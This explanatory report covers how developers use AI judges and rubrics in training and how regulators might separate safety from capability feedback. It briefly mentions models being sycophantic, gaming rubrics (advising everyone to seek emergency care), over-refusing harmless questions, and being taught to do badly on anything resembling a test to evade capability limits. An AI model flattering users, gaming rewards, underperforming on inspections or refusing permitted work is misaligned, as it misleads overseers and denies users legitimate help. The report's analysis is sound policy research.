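DeepSeek-V3.2, from December 2025, relied on judges for longer. According to *DeepSeek-V3.2*, DeepSeek merged reasoning, agent and human-preference training into one stage lasting thousands of steps. Fixed rules rewarded reasoning and agent tasks, and a generative reward model scored general tasks using a separate rubric for each prompt. This judge is the same general kind of model as Liu and colleagues' DeepSeek-GRM, but DeepSeek doesn't say they are the same model.

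Speciale, an experimental version of V3.2, used AI feedback only to train ability. DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning on reasoning data alone and added the proof-grading method from *DeepSeekMath-V2*. It scored 35 out of 42 on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, a gold-medal result. The main version of V3.2 was also trained on general tasks, but there is no way to tell whether their rubrics covered harm. In separate technical documentation for V3.2, DeepSeek (2026) describes where the training data came from but doesn't mention reward models or safety criteria.

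*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) drops scalar reward models. For tasks that are hard to check, the policy itself is the generative reward model. DeepSeek collects prompts with rubrics, has the model judge answers against them, and uses reinforcement learning to improve both its judging and its answers. The company expects the model's reasoning ability to make it a better judge. It reports "highly robust scoring" from a small but varied set of human annotations, but gives no figures to support this.

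V4 also changed how the rewards reach the finished model. DeepSeek first trains specialists in areas such as mathematics, coding, agent tasks and instruction-following. It then trains one final model to imitate more than ten of them by minimising

w_1 × KL(π ‖ π_1) + w_2 × KL(π ‖ π_2) + …

Here π is the final model, π_1, π_2 and so on are the specialists, and the weights reflect each specialist's importance. The final model writes an answer, and training moves its probabilities for every next token toward the relevant specialist's. This provides much more detailed feedback than a single reward for the whole answer. The AI judge therefore affects the final model only indirectly, through the specialists it helped train.

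DeepSeek balanced different aims in V3.2 by mixing rewards and prompts in one stage. In V4, the balance depends on the weights and on which specialists exist. DeepSeek doesn't name safety among its example areas, and the report's table of contents lists tests of Chinese writing, search, office work and coding but no safety evaluation. V4 may well have had safety training, but readers can't learn from the report who judged it or how well it worked.

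### Two other open-weight recipes

Alibaba described a more conventional mixture in its *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025). The last stage of reinforcement learning covered more than 20 kinds of task. Fixed rules scored some answers, an older Qwen model compared others with a reference answer, and a reward model trained on human preferences scored the rest. Alibaba said it wanted the model to follow instructions and formats, use tools, and give helpful, engaging and well-written answers. Scores on the hardest mathematics and coding tests fell slightly after the later stages, which the developers accepted to make the model more versatile.

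Alibaba doesn't list safety among its aims for this stage, yet Qwen3 had the best average in Moonshot's jailbreak tests. Qwen3's preference model may have learned from its human labellers to favour safe answers, or the safety may have come from earlier training. The fact that a developer doesn't mention safety rewards is therefore poor evidence that its model is unsafe.

According to Zhipu AI's 2025 report on GLM-4.5, the model's general reinforcement learning used about 5,000 prompts and combined human and AI feedback. People compared answers on qualities that included instruction-following, safety and factual correctness. A reward model trained on their overall preferences combined safety and correctness into a single score, much as a medical rubric does. An AI judge used one kind of rubric for prompts with a known answer and another for prompts without one.

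### OpenAI's graders for safety

OpenAI has published more about how it trains models to be safe than about how it grades their general ability. Its safety methods use the same parts as the pipelines above but start from a written policy about what the model should refuse.

In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (2024), Mu, Helyar and colleagues broke that policy into short statements that a language model could check, such as "the answer contains an apology" or "the answer is judgmental". This extended the rubric-based classifier that OpenAI had used for GPT-4. The policy's reward was

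total reward = helpfulness score + Σ w_i φ_i

where φ_i is based on the grader's estimate of how likely statement i is to be true, and the helpfulness score comes from a separate reward model. Suppose the helpfulness model gives 2.0 to bomb-making instructions and −1.0 to a polite refusal. The rules then have to favour the refusal by more than 3.0 for it to win. The researchers therefore chose the weights by fitting them to artificial answers whose correct order they already knew.

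"Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety" describes a model trained with separate judges for safety and helpfulness, whose scores were combined into one reward. The paper measures safety with a score that is high only if a model both avoids unsafe content and answers harmless requests. The model trained with rules scored 97.1, compared with 91.7 for one trained on human safety feedback, and its results on common tests of ability stayed about the same.

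Later in 2024, Guan, Joglekar and colleagues introduced *Deliberative Alignment* for OpenAI's reasoning models. They wanted the model to know the safety policy and reason about it before answering:

1. A model receives a prompt together with the relevant policy, and writes a chain of thought and an answer.
2. A judge that can read the policy scores these examples, and the researchers keep the best.
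3. The new model learns to imitate the remaining examples without seeing the policy, so it has to remember what the policy requires.
4. In reinforcement learning, a judge with the policy rewards good answers to safety-related prompts.

The judge reads the chain of thought in the second step but not in the fourth, in keeping with OpenAI's practice of not grading it directly during reinforcement learning. The resulting o1 model resisted jailbreaks better than GPT-4o and refused fewer harmless requests. Training with this safety judge required a capable model, because the model has to reason correctly about which rule applies.

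Both methods still teach the model to choose between helping and refusing. That works badly for questions with legitimate and dangerous uses, such as one about igniting fireworks. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025), Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues at OpenAI instead rewarded the most helpful answer that stays within the safety policy:

reward = helpfulness × safety

Both scores lie between 0 and 1. These numbers are invented:

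| Answer to the fireworks question | Helpfulness | Safety | Product | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact instructions | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 1.0 |
| Bare refusal | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| General safety advice and where to get training | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.7 |

Adding the safety and usefulness scores can leave a dangerous but useful answer only slightly behind a refusal, so a small error in either score could reverse their order. Multiplying the scores gives the dangerous answer no reward, however useful it is. It also stops the model from earning a high reward by refusing, since a safe but useless answer scores close to zero.

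OpenAI used safe-completion training for GPT-5. The researchers also compared it with refusal training on the same starting model, so their evidence doesn't rest only on differences between two releases. Safe-completion training made answers more helpful and improved safety on questions with both legitimate and dangerous uses. The model's remaining mistakes tended to be less severe. Of the methods here, this one ties helpfulness and safety together most closely, because an answer must score on both to earn a reward.

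### What OpenAI and Anthropic disclose about general training

OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 (August 2025) describes another judged behaviour, sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. OpenAI scored responses for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal to reduce it. On OpenAI's own test, the sycophancy score for GPT-5's main model was roughly a third of GPT-4o's. Kimi K2's critic also penalises flattery, but Moonshot presents this as part of good conversation and a way to prevent reward hacking, while OpenAI reports sycophancy alongside its safety results.

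Neither this system card nor OpenAI's later post about accidentally grading chains of thought fully describes what the AI graders reward or how the company combines their scores.

Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 (May 2025) lists human feedback, Constitutional AI and the training of selected character traits as ways of making the models helpful, honest and harmless. In January 2026, the company published a much longer constitution, which it said Claude uses to generate training data, including example conversations, responses that fit the constitution and rankings of possible responses.

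Those rankings are AI feedback, but the text that guides them is much broader than the first constitution. It covers honesty, ethics and how to be genuinely helpful, and it says that an unhelpful answer isn't automatically a safe one. Anthropic doesn't say how much of Claude's training uses the rankings or what they add to its safety or ability.

The table compares the pipelines. "Not stated" means that the developer's description of the pipeline names no such criteria.

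| Pipeline | Judge | Safety criteria | Capability criteria | One judge for both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2 | The policy as critic, plus separate judges and fixed checks | Unpublished rubrics for jailbreaks | Published rubrics for conversation; correct answers; tests | Partly: the critic's aims include both, but jailbreaks have their own judge |
| DeepSeek-V3 | The model's own votes for general tasks | Not stated | General quality | Unclear |
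| DeepSeek-R1 | Two reward models and fixed rules | Safe or unsafe answers | Helpfulness; correct answers | No |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Generative reward model and fixed rules | Not stated | A rubric for each general prompt; correct answers | Unclear |
| DeepSeek-V4 | The policy itself and fixed rules, then imitation of specialists | Not stated | Rubrics for tasks that are hard to check; correct answers | Unclear |
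| Qwen3 | An older Qwen model, a preference model and fixed rules | Not stated | Instructions, tools, helpfulness, style | Unclear |
| GLM-4.5 | A preference model and an AI judge with rubrics | Part of the human preference labels | Instructions and factual correctness | Yes, in the preference model |
| Rule-based rewards | A grader for the rules and a helpfulness model | Short statements drawn from the safety policy | Helpfulness | No: the scores are added |
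| Deliberative alignment | A judge with access to the policy | The written safety policy | Outside the method | No |
| Safe-completion training | Scores for safety and helpfulness | The written safety policy | Helpfulness within that policy | Two scores, multiplied into one reward |
| Claude, 2026 | Claude, ranking responses | The constitution | The constitution's account of helpfulness | The same text serves both; the details are unpublished |

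## Whether safety feedback can be told apart from capability feedback

The published accounts of Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V4 make clear that language models supplied some of the reward, but an outsider can't always tell whether they were grading for harm, for skill or for both. The distinction would matter if governments restricted the use of AI to improve AI and wanted to leave safety training alone. Legislators would then have to define safety-only feedback, meaning feedback that serves only to make a model less harmful. The phrase has at least four senses:

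- Use: the developer uses the feedback only to reduce harm.
- Mechanism: the method can train harmlessness and nothing else.
- Criteria: the judge's instructions concern only harm.
- Effect: the trained model becomes less harmful without becoming more capable.

### Four cases

In 2022, Anthropic used AI-labelled harmlessness comparisons only to reduce harm. The criteria were almost entirely about safety, although a few of the 16 principles also mentioned being helpful or polite. The effect was also mostly on safety, since crowdworkers found the models more harmless and slightly less helpful. But the method was general, and Google used it to train a better summariser by putting a different question in the judge's prompt.

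A medical criterion such as "tells the user to seek emergency care" is worded as a safety criterion. But it usually belongs to a rubric like HealthBench's, next to criteria for accuracy and completeness, and developers train on such rubrics to get a better medical assistant. Its effect depends on the other rubrics in the training set. Suppose 200 of 1,000 prompts describe emergencies, and only their rubrics mention emergency care. A policy can then earn every available point for this criterion by telling everyone to seek emergency care, including people with a mild cold. That takes no medical knowledge, and it does little for safety if users learn to ignore the warning. If the other 800 rubrics penalise needless referrals, the policy scores well only by recognising which patients are in danger. That is a diagnostic skill, so the better the developer designs this safety criterion, the more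 medical ability it trains.

The result of Scale AI's medical experiment was closer to a reflex for adding disclaimers than to an improvement in safety. The policy met far more of the criteria that required safety disclaimers, but the panel's safety rating fell slightly.

When one judge scores both safety and writing, the use and the effect are mixed from the start. Whether anyone can separate them afterwards depends on the arithmetic. If the developer adds a safety score s to a writing score w, the GRPO advantage splits into two parts:

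A_i = (s_i − mean(s)) / sd + (w_i − mean(w)) / sd

Here sd is the standard deviation of the total scores. Suppose four answers have safety scores of 1, 1, 0 and 0 and writing scores of 0.2, 0.8, 0.4 and 0.6. The second answer's advantage is +1.46, of which +0.91 comes from safety and +0.55 from writing. An auditor who had both sets of scores could calculate this split for every answer in the run, but nobody could do so if the judge gave only a single overall verdict. The advantage also doesn't split cleanly when the developer multiplies the scores, as OpenAI does for safe completions, because the value of being safer then depends on how helpful the answer is. Even when the scores are added, both affect the same parameters, so training for better writing can change how the model handles a dangerous request.

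DeepSeek's proof grader is the clearest case of capability feedback. DeepSeek used it to grade proofs for completeness and rigour in order to train a better prover. But the grader arguably belongs in safety research too, because DeepSeek also rewarded the prover for honesty, and because a proof grader helps people supervise work they can't easily check alone, which was one of Anthropic's aims in 2022.

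The table shows whether each case is safety-only in each sense.

| Case | Use | Mechanism | Criteria | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparison, 2022 | Yes | No | Mostly | Nearly |
| "Tells the user to seek emergency care" | Rarely | No | Yes | Not if it works well |
| One judge for safety and writing | No | No | In part | No |
| Proof grader | No | No | No | No |

Classifying feedback by mechanism gives the same result in every case, so it can't help a regulator tell safety feedback from capability feedback. The other senses of the distinction lead to the same classification for the proof grader and nearly the same one for the 2022 comparison. They lead to different classifications for the medical criterion, and much current rubric training uses similar criteria.

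### Lost, never there, or still in the criteria

The early link between AI feedback and safety was more a habit than a property of the method, since it lasted less than a year and involved only a few companies. In early 2023, a company that said it trained on AI feedback was very probably training harmlessness. Today the same statement could refer to medicine, proofs, essays or jailbreaks. The formulas have stayed the same, but outsiders can no longer infer the purpose of the training from the method, which is the best argument for the view that AI feedback was once a safety technique and has stopped being one.

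The formulas contain no term for harm, and a footnote in Constitutional AI already allowed for AI labels on helpfulness. A sceptic could therefore say that the method had nothing to lose as a safety technique beyond one choice of labels. But that choice can decide whether a model helps someone break into a neighbour's wifi. And if a safety technique had to contain a term for harm, no general training method would count as one, including human feedback.

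Feedback can also be classed as safety feedback by its criteria, regardless of what else the developer trains. This approach is attractive because people can read criteria. An auditor can count the safety criteria, add up their weights, or delete them and retrain to see what changes. In AMARIS, for example, anyone with the rubrics could have noticed, without testing the policy, that the number of adaptive safety criteria fell during training.

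A rubric records what the developer asked for, but the policy learns from what the judge rewards. A weak judge gives credit for criteria that an answer doesn't meet, and Kimi K2's critic may weigh its rubrics against its own "internal priors", which nobody has written down. An auditor who reads only the rubric would miss both effects. The medical criterion is also hard to classify, because its text is about safety but the skill it trains is medical.

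### Whether judging harm is a separate skill

An audit of the criteria would be more useful if a developer could also build a judge that recognises harm but does little else well. If skill at judging harm rises with general ability, allowing developers to build an excellent safety judge also allows them to build an excellent judge of proofs and code.

Reward-model benchmarks offer some evidence because they score safety and capability separately. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can pick the one right answer out of four, so guessing scores 25%. It has 183 mathematics prompts and 450 safety prompts, which test whether a judge prefers the answer that correctly helps or correctly declines. Researchers still use the benchmark this way, and *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, reports safety and mathematics as separate subsets. The scores below come from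 Malik and colleagues' ranking of top judges in mid-2025, and developers have since replaced several of these models.

| Judge | Safety | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 | 96.9% | 67.2% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 77.6% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.2-3B | 93.1% | 69.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90.9% | 85.2% |
| Allen Institute judge built on Llama 3.1 8B | 89.6% | 61.7% |
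| Claude Opus 4 | 89.5% | 74.9% |
| Allen Institute judge built on Llama 3.1 70B | 88.4% | 69.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.1% | 89.8% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro was the best of the 21 ranked judges at mathematics and the worst at safety. Across the 21 judges, the correlation between the two scores is about −0.2. Without the two Gemini models it is about +0.1, but with so few judges neither figure is distinguishable from zero. The ranking includes only judges with high averages, which tends to hide a positive correlation because judges that are bad at both are left out.

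Comparing judges from the same developer avoids some of that problem, but the results are mixed. Skywork's judge improved at both skills when its developers used a Llama model with eight billion parameters instead of three billion. When the Allen Institute used a much larger Llama model, its judge gained eight points in mathematics but lost 1.2 points in safety. That loss is within the margin of error, since a score near 90% on 450 prompts has a standard error of about 1.4 points.

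Malik and colleagues also trained judges on different combinations of base model and preference data. For mathematics, the base model mattered far more than the data. Judges built on a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model beat judges built on Llama models ten times the size. For safety, the choice of data clearly mattered, and one of the two datasets was particularly helpful.

A plausible reason for this is that the right answer to a safety question, such as whether a model should explain how to pick a lock, depends partly on a policy somebody has chosen, while a proof is valid or invalid whoever grades it. A more capable judge can apply the policy to harder cases, but it can't know what the policy is through ability alone. Gemini may therefore have scored low because Google's policy differs from the benchmark's, not because Gemini is poor at recognising harm. On RubricBench, Gemini 3 Flash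 judged safety far better with human criteria than with its own, which fits this explanation.

General ability still matters up to a point. Constitutional AI's larger models were better at judging subtle harms, especially when they reasoned first, and OpenAI's deliberative alignment needed a model that could work out which rule applied. The ranking includes no weak judges, so it can't show how much of the strong judges' skill at judging harm came with general ability. For strong judges, the evidence favours the people who look to the criteria, because a good part of the skill seems to come from written standards and training data that people could inspect.

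The ranking gives less support to the idea that a judge can be good at safety without being useful for capability training. The judge with the highest safety score picked the right solution to a mathematics problem 67% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. A developer with permission to use that judge for safety could also use it to train a model in mathematics, though less effectively than with Gemini.

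A judge's test scores also don't show how it will affect a policy, so an inspector who wants to know has to test the trained policy. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that among the top judges of the time, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse training results. Malik and colleagues trained policies with 17 judges and found that judges scoring anywhere from 49.8% to 68.5% produced similarly good policies, provided that the judge and the policy came from the same model family and the judge's training prompts resembled the policy's.

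### The wording of proposed restrictions

ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI development, made "No AIs improving other AIs" one of the safety conditions in its 2024 plan, *A Narrow Path*. The plan's executive summary doesn't mention AI feedback, graders or synthetic data (training data written by a model). In an online discussion of the plan, one reader argued that the condition would be either too unpopular to implement or too weak to be useful. The plan's writers replied that it applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems that developers find through mathematical optimisation rather than write by hand.

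Another reader pointed out that this covers ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. It also covers every judge that is a language model, because training sets a judge's parameters. Taken literally, the condition would prohibit both Anthropic's harmlessness labels and DeepSeek's proof grader. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* reports that the group has since written draft bills for the UK and the US, so legislators could have to decide how to treat safety training.

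The most detailed proposal is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligence. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has fifteen articles, none of which mentions AI feedback, AI graders or synthetic data.

The nearest wording is in the definitions, where "methods used to create frontier models" include data generation, reinforcement learning algorithms and other post-training, but exclude methods that leave a trained model's parameters unchanged, such as prompting. Training a policy on a judge's scores is clearly one of these methods. A new rubric is harder to classify, because it is only a prompt for the judge but changes what the policy learns.

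The draft limits training mainly by the amount of computation, which it counts in floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic):

| Size of training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Prohibited |
| Post-training above 10²³ operations, including any further training of older models | Prohibited |
| Above 10²² operations, but within those limits | Inspectors must approve the run, which may use only techniques on an approved list |
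| Up to 10²² operations | No approval needed |

Scher and colleagues would have preferred to limit what the trained model can do, but they point out that nobody can confidently predict this before training. A limit on computation applies equally to safety feedback and capability feedback, and would leave much of both unrestricted. Scher and colleagues estimate that 16 H100s, Nvidia's standard AI chips of a few years ago, would take about a week to reach 10²² operations. Hugging Face trained Zephyr on GPT-4's ratings in two to four hours on 16 processors, so a similar run would use at most about 2% of that amount. It would also stay within the limit of 16 H100s, or the equivalent, for unmonitored groups of chips.

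The approved list wouldn't separate safety feedback from capability feedback either. If it lists techniques, it can include or exclude reinforcement learning from AI feedback, but the technique is the same whether the judge checks for harm or for errors in a proof.

A different article restricts research into training methods that would significantly increase the capabilities of general-purpose models, regardless of how much computation is involved. It has no separate exemption for work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. Research on harmlessness would be lawful if it left general ability unchanged, but a safety method that made models much more capable would not be. Work on a specific application, such as medical diagnosis, is also permitted if it doesn't advance general ability. That condition could be hard to meet with rubrics. When researchers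 at Los Alamos trained a model on rubrics from technical documents, its scores also rose on separate tests of science and mathematics.

### Three ways to write an exemption

Suppose a government bans using AI models to train other AI models but wants to exempt safety feedback. It could define the exemption by the developer's purpose, the judge's criteria, or how much more capable the trained model becomes.

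An exemption by purpose would let a developer use AI feedback if the aim was to reduce harm. To check that aim, an inspector would need planning documents, internal messages and interviews with staff. MIRI's draft would provide some of this by allowing auditors inside high-risk organisations and interviews with researchers. But developers can easily present their motives selectively. The developer of a proof grader could truthfully call it research on supervising advanced AI, because Anthropic described its own work in similar terms. The exemption would also exclude useful safety training done for commercial reasons. A company would lose the exemption if it added the emergency-care criterion to improve a medical product, but not if it added the same criterion for safety.

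If safety feedback were exempted based on the judge's criteria, inspectors would check the judge's instructions rather than the developer's motive. Every item in those instructions would have to concern harm. Inspectors would need the rubrics, the weights, the code that combines the verdicts, the judge itself, and a sample of its decisions to check that it follows the instructions. MIRI's draft would give them all the training code and data for a monitored run, which should include most of this.

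One practical obstacle is the number of criteria inspectors would have to read. The Los Alamos team's 100,000 rubrics had five to ten criteria each, or perhaps 750,000 in total. At ten seconds per criterion, reading them would take about 2,100 hours, roughly a year of full-time work. Inspectors would probably use a language model to sort them, as Scale AI did with its own, and would then depend on that model's judgement of what counts as harm. Another obstacle is that some rubrics change during training. Under MIRI's draft, inspectors can approve a set of small modifications in advance, but if a model rewrites the rubric every few steps, they would have to either approve changes constantly or approve a very broad set in advance.

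Careful wording could also turn almost any skill into a safety criterion. "Does not harm the user by giving a wrong calculation" would exempt all of arithmetic, and "contains no security flaws" would exempt much of programming. An inspector could reject such criteria, but a strict reading would also reject some of the best safety training. OpenAI's safe-completion method, for instance, needs its helpfulness score because a policy could otherwise earn the maximum reward by refusing everything.

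Measuring the gain in capability avoids arguments about words. The inspector tests the model after training and compares it with a control:

gain = score after the run − score after the same run without the AI feedback

The exemption applies if the gain stays below a limit. To check this, the inspector needs both versions of the model, the means to repeat the run, and many test questions that the developer hasn't seen. GPQA-Diamond has 198 questions, and with scores near 50%, the difference between two independent results has a standard error of about five points. A gain would have to be about ten points for luck to be an unlikely explanation. To detect a two-point gain with the same confidence, the inspector would need about 5,000 questions, or somewhat fewer if both versions answered the same ones.

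A developer could stay under the limit by dividing the training into ten runs that each gain 1.5 points, unless the law counts the total. It could also train skills that the tests don't cover, or teach the model to do badly on anything that looks like a test. An honest developer might exceed the limit even if its model gained no new ability. According to the DeepSeek-R1 paper, the model could have scored above 70% on a test of Chinese factual questions, instead of 63.7%, if safety training hadn't made it refuse some of them. Training such a model to stop refusing harmless questions could raise its score by several points without teaching it any new facts.

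Another problem is that the gain is known only once the more capable model exists. MIRI's draft would partly address this by letting inspectors request copies of the model during training and order a pause if they find worrying abilities.

The table applies the three exemptions to the earlier cases.

| Case | By purpose | By criteria | By measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness comparison, 2022 | Exempt | Exempt if inspectors tolerate words such as "helpful" | Probably exempt |
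| "Tells the user to seek emergency care" | Exempt only if the developer's aim is safety | Exempt | Not exempt if the model gets much better at medicine and the tests cover it |
| One judge for safety and writing | Exempt only if the developer runs the safety part separately | Only the safety criteria are exempt | Depends on what the writing criteria teach |
| Proof grader | Exempt if it counts as research on supervision | Not exempt | Not exempt |

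The most workable rule would probably classify feedback by both its written criteria and the measured gain in capability. Inspectors could approve the criteria before training, allowing those for helpfulness where they prevent needless refusals, and then test copies of the model as it learns. The tests would catch a judge that rewards something other than what its instructions describe, and the written criteria would give the developer a reasonable idea in advance of what is lawful. The developer's purpose would add little except as evidence of bad faith. The medical criterion would still be in dispute, because a model that recognises emergencies is both safer and more capable, and the law would have to state how much medical skill to allow for the sake of safety.

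A government could avoid these distinctions by regulating which model does the judging. In June 2026, the AI researcher Jeremy Howard suggested that the lab with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for work on frontier AI, while everyone else could (quoted in Willison, 2026). Howard doesn't favour slowing down self-improvement himself, but he argued that a lab that does should accept this rule. An inspector would only have to establish which model produced the scores. But the rule would stop the leading lab from using its best judge to look for harm in its next model. The lab could also comply easily by using a slightly older judge, and the success of DynamicRubric's small rubric writer suggests that a good reward doesn't require the largest model.
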